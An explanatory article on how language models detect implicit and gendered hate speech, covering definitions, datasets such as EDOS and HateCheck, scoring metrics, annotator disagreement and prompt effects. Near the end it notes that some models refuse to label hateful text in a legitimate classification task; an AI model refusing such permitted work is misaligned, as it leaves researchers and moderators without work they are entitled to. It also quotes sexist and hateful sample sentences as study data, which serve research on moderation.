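# Detecting Implicit and Gendered Hate Speech with Large Language Models

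## What counts as implicit and as gendered hate speech

Hate speech is an attack on people for a protected characteristic, which is an attribute such as sex, race, religion or disability listed in a law or a website's rules. Human moderators once decided which posts qualified. Software now makes many of these decisions, often using a large language model, a system that learns to predict text from enormous amounts of it. These models detect slurs and threats well but are worse at detecting hostility that a reader has to infer. Hostility towards women poses a further difficulty because people disagree about how much of it is hate speech.

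International law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's working version covers communication that attacks a person or group, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of who they are. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16* (2022) is more exact. It covers expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against a person or group, or that denigrates them, "by reason of" characteristics including sex and gender identity. Under this wording, an attack on a woman or a Muslim counts only if the target's sex or religion is the reason for it.

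Much research on online abuse has measured toxicity rather than hate speech. The standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably make someone leave the conversation. This definition depends on how readers will react and ignores why the speaker attacked anyone. It can therefore include a tirade against a referee that isn't hateful and miss a polite but hateful paragraph on which race is fit for which job. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found that researchers repeatedly used toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech. Jigsaw will switch the service off on 31 December 2026,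 according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but those results will remain in the literature.

Profanity is also a poor guide to hate speech, because people swear in friendly conversation and plenty of hate speech contains no profanity. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected posts by American hate groups, removed those with known slurs and swear words, and asked people to label the rest. The labellers marked about a quarter of some 19,000 posts as implicitly hateful.

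That leaves personal abuse, which attacks someone as an individual. OpenAI's moderation service, which scores texts for several kinds of harm, limits its hate category to attacks on grounds such as race, gender or religion. It classifies hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment.

### Explicit and implicit hate

Explicit hate speech makes its attack with slurs, threats or open contempt. Implicit hate speech leaves the reader to work the attack out. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, give a mild pair that shows the difference: "Women are weak" states its claim, while "women cry" only suggests emotional weakness. (They use the pair to illustrate implicit bias, which is something else: an association that a person or a model has without avowing it. The author of an implicitly hateful post may know exactly what the post means.)

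Readers can infer the hateful meaning from a stereotype, irony, a coded word or an unstated premise. A stereotype ties a group to a bad trait, often through a question or an anecdote. Irony expresses hostility in a sentence that means the reverse of its words. ElSherief and colleagues quote the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", whose writer is complaining that the company supposedly hires only foreigners. A coded word looks ordinary, but insiders understand it as a name for the target, so the writer can deny the hateful meaning. An unstated premise is a claim that the reader must supply for the sentence to make sense.

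ElSherief and colleagues sort implicit hate more finely, into white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats and intimidation. These six types overlap, and together they covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in the sample. But the sample came from groups with eight ideologies, including white nationalist, anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant ones, and none of the eight is organised around hostility to women. This limitation shows in the "white grievance" category, which as written excludes the claim that men are the true victims of sexism, even though that claim uses the same tactic.

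*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) starts from the best-known example of an unstated premise, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Readers infer a claim about women's abilities from this sentence, although it states none and contains no insult. People seldom argue against something nobody would do, so the speaker presumably thinks that hiring more women would mean lowering the standards. That would be true only if too few women already met them. The speaker gives no reason for this, such as a shortage of applicants or a biased panel, so readers supply the explanation that comes to mind most easily, that women are less qualified.

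The last step relies on a stereotype that speaker and reader both know. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) puts men into the same sentence and judges that the result "does not quite carry the same level of harm". The grammar and logic are unchanged, but the belief that men are less qualified is not common, so the reader cannot rely on it. Context can also easily defeat the inference. If a fire service had proposed an easier fitness test for female recruits, someone could object to that proposal without believing anything about women in general. Sap and colleagues themselves call the sentence "arguably innocuous", and their labelling scheme records whether a post is offensive separately from whether its author meant to offend. Recovering the implied claim is therefore the harder part of a model's job, but the model must still determine whether the claim amounts to hate in that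 setting.

### Misogyny, sexism and the kindly version

Misogyny is hostility or contempt directed at women as women. Sexism is broader and includes views that the people who hold them think of as compliments. The usual account comes from *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (Glick and Fiske, 1996), which tested a questionnaire on 2,250 people in six studies. It distinguishes hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, from benevolent sexism, an attitude that feels positive to the person who holds it. One hostile item on the questionnaire is that women seek power by getting control over men. A benevolent item, as reprinted in Carepatron's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, is "Women should be cherished and protected by men."

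People who score high on hostile sexism also tend to score high on benevolent sexism. In *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (1997), Glick and Fiske explain this by pairing a hostile attitude with a benevolent one in each of three areas: the wish to dominate women with the wish to protect them (power), derogatory beliefs with idealisation (differences between the sexes), and hostility with the desire for intimacy (sexuality). Both kinds of attitude help to justify traditional roles. A later review of 654 studies by Orly Bareket and Susan Fiske, which they summarised for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), gives the theory some support. It linked hostile sexism to violence and blocked promotions, and benevolent sexism to women being steered into supporting roles and easier tasks.

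The inventory is useful for describing texts but much less useful as a psychometric test of language models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave it to 17 models and compared the scores with the sexist language in reference letters that the same models wrote. The scores did not predict how sexist the letters were. If anything, models that scored as less sexist tended to write more sexist letters.

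Whether benevolent sexism counts as hate speech depends on the definition. The UN's "discriminatory language" could well include the line about cherishing and protecting women. The Council of Europe's "denigrates" includes it only if the reader already accepts that protection implies weakness. OpenAI's category requires content that expresses, incites or promotes hate, so it probably excludes the line. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest definition, which treats hate speech as an act of discrimination that denies its targets equal opportunities and rights. Under that definition, a warm remark about why women are happier outside management might qualify.

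The harm that Bareket and Fiske describe is a stronger reason to take such remarks seriously than to call them hate, because the label can lead to deletion or prosecution, and a broad definition would cover many ordinary compliments, such as those in wedding speeches. The Council of Europe recognises a category of harmful expression that falls below what criminal or civil law restricts but calls for education or a reply. It seems better to reserve "hate" for contempt, threat or exclusion. Whichever definition is used, a test that penalises a model for not labelling a compliment as hate partly measures whether the model agrees with the test-maker's definition.

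The other dispute is whether abuse of a single woman counts as gendered hate speech. The UN and Council of Europe definitions both cover attacks on one person, so the answer depends on whether the abuse is based on her gender. "You misread the budget, you fool" would work as well against a man, but "Go back to the kitchen" would not. Much real abuse falls between these examples, especially gendered slurs aimed at one woman in a quarrel, and labels for it are inconsistent even under careful annotation schemes. Sap and colleagues illustrate a group attack with an insult that ends in a homophobic slur, but one of their sample annotations labels a crude sexual boast that refers to a woman by a gendered slur as targeting an individual and no group.

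The EU's 2008 framework decision on racism (EUR-Lex) defines hatred by race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin, but not by sex. Directive 2024/1385 (Council of the European Union) makes it a crime to incite violence or hatred online against a group defined by gender or "a member of such a group". The preceding article covers cyber harassment of a person and requires no gendered motive. A pile-on against a woman in politics could fall under either article, or both. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes sexualised attacks on women in public roles as a means of undermining their credibility and deterring them from taking part, which is a reason to consider the effect on women as a group even when a post names only one. A moderation system that must choose one label cannot record both kinds of attack, and tests of language models suggest that attacks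 on women are often labelled as personal.

### Harmless texts that look hateful

Counter-speech quotes or describes hate in order to oppose it. For example, a woman might post the full text of a hateful message that a stranger sent her and explain why it is vile. Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves without contempt. Both use the vocabulary of hate without expressing hate, so a system that relies on vocabulary will flag them. Such errors matter because a filter that deletes counter-speech removes something the Council of Europe recommends as a remedy for hate.

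Reclaimed slurs are also hard to classify because whether they are hateful depends on who is speaking, which the text may not show. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that Perspective API scores the sentence alone, so the score is the same whoever wrote it. People also struggle to judge who is speaking. When Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether an author might belong to the group mentioned, agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

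### Three roles for a language model

A language model can deal with hate speech in three roles. As a classifier, it labels posts so that a website can remove them, hide them or send them to a human reviewer. As a filter, it screens what other models take in and produce. Some filters remove documents before training starts, while others check conversations as they happen. OpenAI's service, for example, can return scores for the user's message and the chat model's answer together. As a conversation partner, the model has to reply to users. In an example from Lin and Li, a user asks whether men are better at leadership. The model may reject the premise and still prefer men when it has to pick candidates for a leadership post.

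Unlike the first two roles, which require only a label, a conversation requires an answer, and a model that labels a claim correctly can still answer it badly. The roles also affect one another. Perspective API labeled training data, filtered the text that models learned from, and graded what those models wrote. If the tool misses a kind of hate when filtering, that hate gets into the training text, and the tool then misses it again when grading the models' output.

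### Counting the errors

Suppose that a classifier goes through 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hateful posts | 60 | 40 |
| 900 harmless posts | 90 | 810 |

The false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that the classifier misses, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. In the 2025 study, Hartmann and colleagues call a high false negative rate under-moderation and a high false positive rate over-moderation. Accuracy is nearly useless here because the classifier gets 870 of the 1,000 posts right, or 87%, while a program that never flagged anything would get 90%.

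F1 avoids that trap by combining two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful (60 of 150, or 0.40), and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches (60 of 100, or 0.60). F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 1.00 = 0.48

Studies often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, which is about 0.70 here. F1 also depends on the share of hateful posts in the test set. If the same classifier had the same two error rates on 500 hateful and 500 harmless posts, its F1 for the hateful class would rise from 0.48 to 0.71. Scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

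Many systems return a score and leave the user to choose the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate hateful posts from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two hateful posts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hateful post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

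A system can rank posts well and still give misleading scores, since halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If 100 posts each get a score of 0.8 and 55 of them turn out to be hateful, the system is overconfident by 25 percentage points. This happens in practice with Perspective API. According to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised its scores on a set that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.8 is exactly right on such a set, so that four posts with that score are toxic for every one that is harmless. On a website where only one post in ten is toxic, harmless posts are nine times as common as toxic ones, so the ratio becomes four to nine and the same score means about a 31% chance that a post is toxic.

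## How test sets are built and labelled

Scores such as F1 and AUC describe how a classifier did on one set of texts, so they depend on who chose those texts and how people labelled them. The makers of a test set collect or write the texts, define what they are looking for, have people label the texts using that definition, and decide how to score a system against the labels. Choices at any of these steps can make the same classifier look strong or weak.

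Datasets differ in what they count as sexist or hateful. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) defines sexist content as explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, and includes compliments that belittle. Its dataset, EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), therefore contains benevolent sexism that many definitions of hate speech would leave out. EXIST, a yearly contest on finding sexism in social media posts, uses a broader definition. *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) tested models on EXIST tweets with an instruction, based on the contest's guidelines, to answer yes if a tweet is itself sexist, describes a sexist scene or criticises sexist behaviour. A woman's account of a sexist insult from her manager would therefore count as a yes. *HateCheck* (Röttger,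 Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) labels counter-speech as not hateful, so a classifier that had learned EXIST's definition perfectly would fail its counter-speech tests.

### Collecting posts

Hate is rare in ordinary online posts. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse could make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of online content, and sexism is only part of that. A random sample of 10,000 posts might contain a few dozen useful examples, so researchers look where they expect to find hate. The easiest way is to search for slurs, but this mostly finds hate that contains slurs. ElSherief and colleagues report swear words in 69.8% and 73.9% of the hateful posts in two widely used Twitter collections that started from lists of offensive terms.

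In *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights*, Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025) blame keyword searches for the shortage of implicit hate in existing datasets. They cite Ocampo and colleagues (2023), who found that explicit hate was on average about three times as common as implicit hate in seven popular datasets. That ratio doesn't measure how much implicit hate people post, because the searches used to build the datasets were bad at finding it.

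Research on detection has much the same gap. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 17 of the studies (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate, and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness.

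Searching for posts also biases a dataset toward whichever authors and topics the search happens to find. If a handful of accounts wrote most of the sexist posts, a classifier can score well by learning those writers' habits, but it will not score as well on other people's posts. Röttger and colleagues list these biases among the known faults of hate speech datasets, and cite evidence that classifiers trained on one dataset do poorly on others.

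Enriching a sample with hateful posts also makes a classifier look more precise than it would be on a real website, where harmless posts are more common. If a classifier catches 90% of sexist posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about 74% of its flags would be correct on EDOS, where 24% of the posts are sexist, but only about 8% would be correct on a website where 1% are.

ElSherief and colleagues built *Latent Hatred*, a collection of hate-group posts, without searching for slurs. They downloaded 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 by the three most-followed accounts in each of eight ideological clusters listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation. They kept tweets that contained at least one of the 25 words most typical of each ideology. They also removed slurs, swear words and anything an older classifier flagged as offensive. Three crowdworkers (people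 paid online for small tasks) labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. All three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets, and about half of the labels were decided by a two-to-one vote.

Sorting the implicit posts into six types proved too hard for crowdworkers, who agreed less than 30% of the time in trials. Three trained research assistants did better, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.61 and later 0.55. The number of posts per type was very uneven. Of 4,153 implicit posts, only 134 were irony and 57 were threats. So the team trained a classifier to find more examples of the three rarest types, took others from existing datasets, and had the research assistants label them.

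| Type of implicit hate | Posts before expansion | Posts after | Share after | Missed by the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | 1,455 | 1,538 | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Incitement to violence | 1,176 | 1,269 | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 1,032 | 1,133 | 17.9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority language | 241 | 863 | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| Irony | 134 | 797 | 12.6% | 9.3% |
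| Threats and intimidation | 57 | 666 | 10.5% | 5.5% |

ElSherief and colleagues warn that posts found by one classifier may also be easier for other classifiers to detect. Their results fit this concern, since the three types they added posts to are the ones their best classifier missed least often. Irony might instead be easier to spot than incitement, but that would be odd, and the table is weak evidence for it. The shares after expansion are also a poor measure of how often hate groups use irony.

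The full corpus has 22,584 tweets, and only 3.2% of its hateful posts contain swear words. The dataset is meant to contain little swearing, but this also distorts it, because real writers mix insinuation with swearing and the filter removed most posts that do. Choosing tweets by typical words also made the names of groups such as Jews and Black people common in the hateful tweets, and the classifiers that the team trained on the tweets flagged too many harmless posts that mentioned those groups.

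### Recording what a post implies

A yes-or-no label can't show whether a system understood a post or guessed. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, which Sap and colleagues released with *Social Bias Frames*, also records annotators' reasoning. Three crowdworkers in the United States or Canada read each of its 44,671 posts and judged whether it could offend anyone, whether the writer probably meant to offend, and whether it was lewd. Workers who thought a post might offend also recorded whether it was aimed at a group and, if so, which group and what it implied about them. They wrote these implications as short sentences in a set pattern, such as "women are less qualified". The corpus contains about 34,000 different pairings of a group with an implied claim.

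The corpus provides a much more demanding test than a label does, but free-text answers are hard to score. The usual automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that a model's answer shares with a human's. ElSherief and colleagues, who collected implied claims in the same way, describe a post for which the model wrote that non-white people are inferior and the labeller wrote that white people are superior to other races. The model's answer is a fair reading of the post, but the two sentences share few words. They concluded that the measures may make models look worse than they are. A model can also raise its score by naming the right group and adding a common stereotype, because many human answers follow the set pattern.

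Three Reddit forums for offensive jokes supplied 13,934 posts, or 31% of the corpus. ElSherief and colleagues complain that 31% of the posts are questions that lead up to a mean joke, a form that a classifier can learn without learning what the jokes mean. Other posts come from white-supremacist sites and from r/Incels, a forum that Reddit banned for inciting violence against women.

The form itself may lead workers to report more than they see in a post. Sap and colleagues asked for two to four stereotypes for each group a worker named, so a worker who saw only one implied claim, or a plain insult with no claim behind it, had a reason to think of more. They also asked whether a post could offend *anyone*, because earlier work had shown that this question catches more offensive posts, but it also invites a yes for posts that the worker finds harmless. Even so, two workers gave the same answer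 on offensiveness only 76% of the time. The corpus has nonetheless become a common source of material on women. Muti and colleagues, for instance, took the English posts for their test of implicit misogyny from a filtered version called SBIC+ and paired them with an Italian set, ImplicIT-Mis.

### Writing the texts to order

Researchers who write their own test sentences can decide how many concern each group and how many are harmless. *ToxiGen* (2022) used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to write them. The researchers gave GPT-3 examples of hateful or harmless statements about a group, and it generated similar ones. For some sentences they also used ALICE, a method in which a toxicity classifier scores possible continuations as GPT-3 writes, and the system favours those the classifier gets wrong. The resulting dataset has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups,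 with toxic and harmless statements balanced for each group. Readers thought humans had written 90.5% of a sample of the machine-written sentences.

Most of ToxiGen's sentences were not labelled by people. Each takes its label from the prompt given to GPT-3, so a sentence generated from a toxic prompt is labelled toxic even if it is innocuous. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) used a small human-labelled subset alongside the large set. To maintain quality, its team dropped every row on which the annotators disagreed or which scored below 4 for toxicity, leaving 1,608 rows. Sentences that look human-written also may not be typical of what people write. GPT-3 generates prejudiced remarks based on patterns in its training text, and ALICE steers the output towards sentences that one particular classifier gets wrong. However, training existing classifiers on ToxiGen improved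 their results on three sets of human-written posts, so its sentences must have a good deal in common with real ones.

HateCheck is a much more controlled test set. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and read earlier studies of classifiers' mistakes. From these they listed 59 abilities that a classifier should have, then kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose correct label was undisputed. Each ability has its own test, of which 18 contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs, questions or odd spellings, and 11 contain harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants".

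Most HateCheck cases come from 460 templates with a gap for a group's name or a slur. Filling the gap for each of seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) gives every group the same sentences, so HateCheck can be used as an identity-swap test. Some sentences were written individually, bringing the total to 3,901 cases. Five trained annotators checked each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed that case and all others from the same template, leaving 3,728.

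This design can expose a failure that an average hides. Röttger and colleagues trained two versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on different collections of tweets. Both reached a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on tweets held back from their own collections, but they correctly classified only 12.8% and 12.0% of HateCheck's negated sentences, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". They had evidently learned to label text as hateful when a group's name appeared near a violent word.

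Annotators agreed almost perfectly on HateCheck, with a chance-corrected score of 0.93, partly because Röttger and colleagues left out contested content. They excluded humour, for example, because one interviewee called it "a value judgment thing". Only one of the 29 tests covers implicit derogation. It has 140 cases, and some are not subtle, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo. The templates also have to make sense for every group, which rules out remarks that work only against women. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding misogynistic tropes in future. The test sentences average about nine words and have no thread, author or occasion. Passing a test therefore shows, as Röttger and colleagues put it, that a particular weakness is absent, but it is poor evidence that a system can handle sexism as people write it.

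*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the HateCheck design to ten languages, with 27 tests in nine of them and 25 in Mandarin. Translation further narrows what the tests cover, since they omit reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

A more recent problem is that language models are trained on text from the public web, where HateCheck's sentences and labels have been available since its release, so a model may already have been trained on the test. *Latent Hatred*, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and EDOS are also free to download, so test sets built from real posts have the same problem. Developers of the largest models seldom publish their training text, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. With templates, researchers can at least easily write new sentences of the same kind and see whether the score drops.

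### Grading sexism: EDOS

EDOS combines several of these methods. Half of its 20,000 posts come from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and half from Reddit forums where the team expected sexism, such as those of incels and men's rights activists. The team sampled each half in six ways so that no single method would shape the set. It chose some posts for their sexist keywords and others from across the range of a toxicity score. One batch consisted of posts on which Perspective API and the team's own sexism classifier strongly disagreed. This mix of methods improves on a keyword search, although seven in ten posts were still chosen by methods that used Perspective's scores.

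Nineteen trained annotators, all women, labelled the posts, with three annotators per post. If the three disagreed on whether a post was sexist, an expert decided. Each sexist post then got one of four categories. Derogation, meaning open insults and demeaning descriptions, makes up 47% of the sexist posts. Animosity, the implicit category, makes up 34% and includes stereotypes, casual gendered slurs and compliments such as "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished". Prejudiced discussion, which denies or excuses discrimination, accounts for 10%, and threats for 9%. A final level of labels divides the four categories into eleven subcategories.

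Scores fall steeply as the labels get finer. The table gives macro-F1 for the contest's winning entries (a different team at each level) and for two later systems, from *SafeSpeech* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and *When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025).

| System | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Best contest entries, 2023 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
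| Tan and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Alajmi and Pergola | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Scores fall partly because guessing correctly gets harder with more classes. A score of 0.56 is respectable when guessing would score 0.06. But the scores on the finer categories overstate how well the systems would work in practice, because those tests contain only posts already known to be sexist. A system in use would first have to find the sexist posts, and its mistakes there would add to its mistakes in sorting them.

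Macro-F1 also gives every class the same weight, however small. Alajmi and Pergola use a small retrained model for clear cases and send doubtful ones to a staged debate, in which a larger model plays a linguist, a psychologist and other characters before another model assigns the label. The debate raised macro-F1 across eleven classes from 0.42 to 0.59. More than four fifths of that rise comes from two classes, backhanded compliments and condescending explanations, which together have 32 test posts. F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.19 on posts that support the mistreatment of individual women, a class with 21 test posts. Differences based on so few posts are not a sound basis for ranking systems.

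Finer labels make it possible to see which kinds of sexism classifiers miss. Kirk and colleagues looked at the 162 of 4,000 EDOS test posts that all ten of the best systems got wrong. About 62% were sexist posts that the systems had labelled as not sexist. Animosity made up 41% of these missed posts, slightly more than its 34% share of all sexist posts. Prejudiced discussion was more over-represented, at 16% of the missed posts but 10% of all sexist posts. In HatEval, an earlier contest on hate against women and immigrants, false alarms made up 89.1% of the top three systems' errors. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtler and more varied sexism in EDOS. If they are right, whether classifiers seem more prone to misses or false alarms depends partly on how the posts were sampled.

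Two team members also reread 100 of those 162 posts and judged that the systems were right and the label wrong in 24 cases. These were the hardest posts in the set, so the overall error rate is surely lower. Nine of the 24 could have been labelled either way, often because a post criticised one woman and nobody could tell whether the writer was attacking women in general.

### When labellers disagree

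Kirk and colleagues wanted annotators to apply a rulebook and set aside their own views, so disagreement was treated as a mistake for an expert to correct. This suits a team with a clear policy to enforce, but works less well where people who understand the rules still disagree. Muti and colleagues asked linguists with expertise in gender issues to sort implicitly misogynistic posts into 13 overlapping types, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.46 for English and 0.34 for Italian. They discussed the difficult cases and kept all the remaining labels as valid readings. This avoids inventing a consensus, but if an annotator missed a joke, that mistake is also kept as a valid reading.

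A majority label hides how much the annotators disagreed. Suppose six people judge two posts. All six call the first sexist, but only four call the second sexist. Both posts get the same label, so a system gets no credit for being less certain about the second. If the six split evenly on a post, there is no majority label.

The EXIST contest keeps annotators' disagreements in its labels. In the 2024 edition, a man and a woman from each of three age bands (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or over) labelled each tweet. Organisers can then score systems against a single "hard" label or against a "soft" label, which is the share of the six annotators who said yes. The contest's own measure is more elaborate, but squared error illustrates the difference. Suppose four of the six said yes to a post, and one system answers 0.67 while another answers 1.0. Both are right against the hard label. Against the soft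 label of 0.67, the first has an error of 0 and the second has an error of (1 − 0.67)², or about 0.11.

The 2025 edition covered memes and TikTok videos as well as tweets. On its hard labels for tweets, the best entry reached an F1 of 0.817 for the sexist class, and Alajmi and Pergola later got 0.823. GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt got 0.704. These scores don't show whether a system misclassifies posts that all the annotators found sexist, which is much worse for a website, or only posts on which they split four to two.

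If women and men, or younger and older people, see sexism differently, a model might be able to imitate how each group labels tweets. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, by telling them to answer as a particular person, such as a 46-year-old woman. They ran each model six times per tweet, with different characters, to imitate the six human annotators. They measured how closely the model's share of yes answers tracked the human share, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match.

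Giving the models characters hardly helped them match the annotators. Llama's answers correlated with the six annotators' labels at 0.59 without a character and at 0.56 with its best set of characters. Gemini did slightly better with men and women as characters (0.62) than without (0.61), but answering as a woman did not bring it closer to the women's labels than answering without a character. Both models matched women's judgements a little more closely than men's, which Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues take as a sign that women's viewpoints shape the models more. Without characters, the gaps are only about 0.02 to 0.03, and each figure for women or men is based on three people per tweet. Each figure for an age band is based on two, so a lower correlation there may just be noise. Newer and larger models may also do better.

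Accuracy alone can hide which annotators' labels a model predicts less well. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with the individual labels behind two datasets, one of them the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and grouped the annotators by gender and ethnicity. For each post, they measured how far a model's stated probabilities were from one annotator's label and from the majority label, and took the difference. Some models predicted the labels of women and non-white annotators accurately but with low confidence. F1 scores don't capture this because they count a correct prediction the same at any level of confidence. But a website that removes only posts scored above a high threshold would leave up more of the posts that those annotators called hateful.

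## How a prompted language model classifies a post

The simplest way for a website to classify a post with a general language model is to prompt the model for a label. The prompt contains an instruction and the post, perhaps with a definition of hate speech and a few worked examples. This method needs no training data, and the website can apply a new policy by editing the prompt. But the label can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the post.

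*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home" as an example of the harmless posts that language models mistake for hate. The headline reports a crime and attacks nobody. It comes from the *Latent Hatred* dataset, which labels it "not hateful".

### The instruction and the definition

Zhang and colleagues asked models in five ways whether a post was hateful. The first prompt asked for a yes or no, the second for a choice between option A (yes) and option B (no), and the third for "hateful" or "neutral" to fill the gap in "It is a ... statement". The fourth asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, and the fifth for a yes or no followed by the name of the target. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. All three are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but they show how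 much a prompt's wording can matter.

The test used 1,200 posts from *Latent Hatred*, half of them hateful and none containing swear words. The table gives two error rates calculated from the published precision and recall. "Missed" is the false negative rate, which is 1 − recall. "False alarms" is the false positive rate, which equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision because half the posts are hateful.

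| Prompt | GPT-3.5 missed | GPT-3.5 false alarms | Llama 2 missed | Llama 2 false alarms | Mixtral missed | Mixtral false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 37% | 20% | 20% | 46% | 17% | 61% |
| Option A or B | 24% | 32% | 31% | 43% | under 1% | 93% |
| Fill the gap | 31% | 25% | 7% | 63% | under 1% | 99% |
| Yes or no, then explain | 28% | 26% | 39% | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| Yes or no, then target | 34% | 22% | 16% | 56% | 19% | 53% |

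The fill-the-gap prompt gave Llama 2 its best F1 score, 0.72, even though the model flagged 63% of harmless posts with it. Anyone choosing a prompt by F1 would have picked this one. A program that flagged every post would have scored 0.67.

The "Option A or B" prompt produced the oddest results. With it, Mixtral flagged every post in a sample from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, harmless or not, yet missed 84% of the hateful statements in a sample from ToxiGen. A habit of answering A would explain the first result but not the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each model shows similar tendencies whatever the prompt. That is broadly true of the other four prompts, but this one made Mixtral useless as a classifier.

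None of the five prompts defined hate speech, so each model had to rely on the sense of the term it had learned in training. The right answer can depend on the definition. Under the Council of Europe's wording, the headline isn't hate speech, because it neither promotes nor justifies the attack. Under an instruction based on the EXIST guidelines, which also count descriptions of sexist scenes, the answer could be yes if the vandals chose the house because women lived there. *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* points out that a model therefore has to fit its labels to the definition in the prompt. A model with a sensible general idea of hate speech can still misapply a website's policy.

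### Examples and reasoning

Worked examples in a prompt help the model distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues put six in each prompt, half of them hateful. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without examples on REACT, a collection of posts in several languages. Examples made most models much better at recognising hate, and small models improved the most. But several models wrongly flagged harmless swearing more often, perhaps because the examples made them more likely to flag any doubtful post.

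A prompt can also ask the model to write out its reasoning, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. A model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it, so the reasoning can affect the label only if it comes first. Zhang and colleagues asked for the label first and the explanation afterwards. Llama 2 and Mixtral still had their lowest false alarm rates with this prompt. The explanations the models wrote after the label can't have caused this, but the explanations in the six worked examples may have helped.

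Ye and colleagues asked for reasoning before the label. They had the model check for profanity or offensive language and then decide whether the text was hateful. Reasoning reduced the errors that swearing caused in larger models but often increased them in smaller ones. The prompt may partly explain the increase, since it made the model write about swearing first. Having the model first identify who the post attacks, and on what grounds, might have had a different effect.

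### The label and the model's confidence

To produce the label, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose that for the headline it gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3. A program that always takes the most probable word will answer "yes" every time, while one that draws words at random according to their probabilities will answer "no" about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues took the most probable word from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but drew at random from Mixtral, so some of Mixtral's errors may be due to chance. Some models refuse to label hateful text, so Ye and colleagues added an instruction not to refuse.

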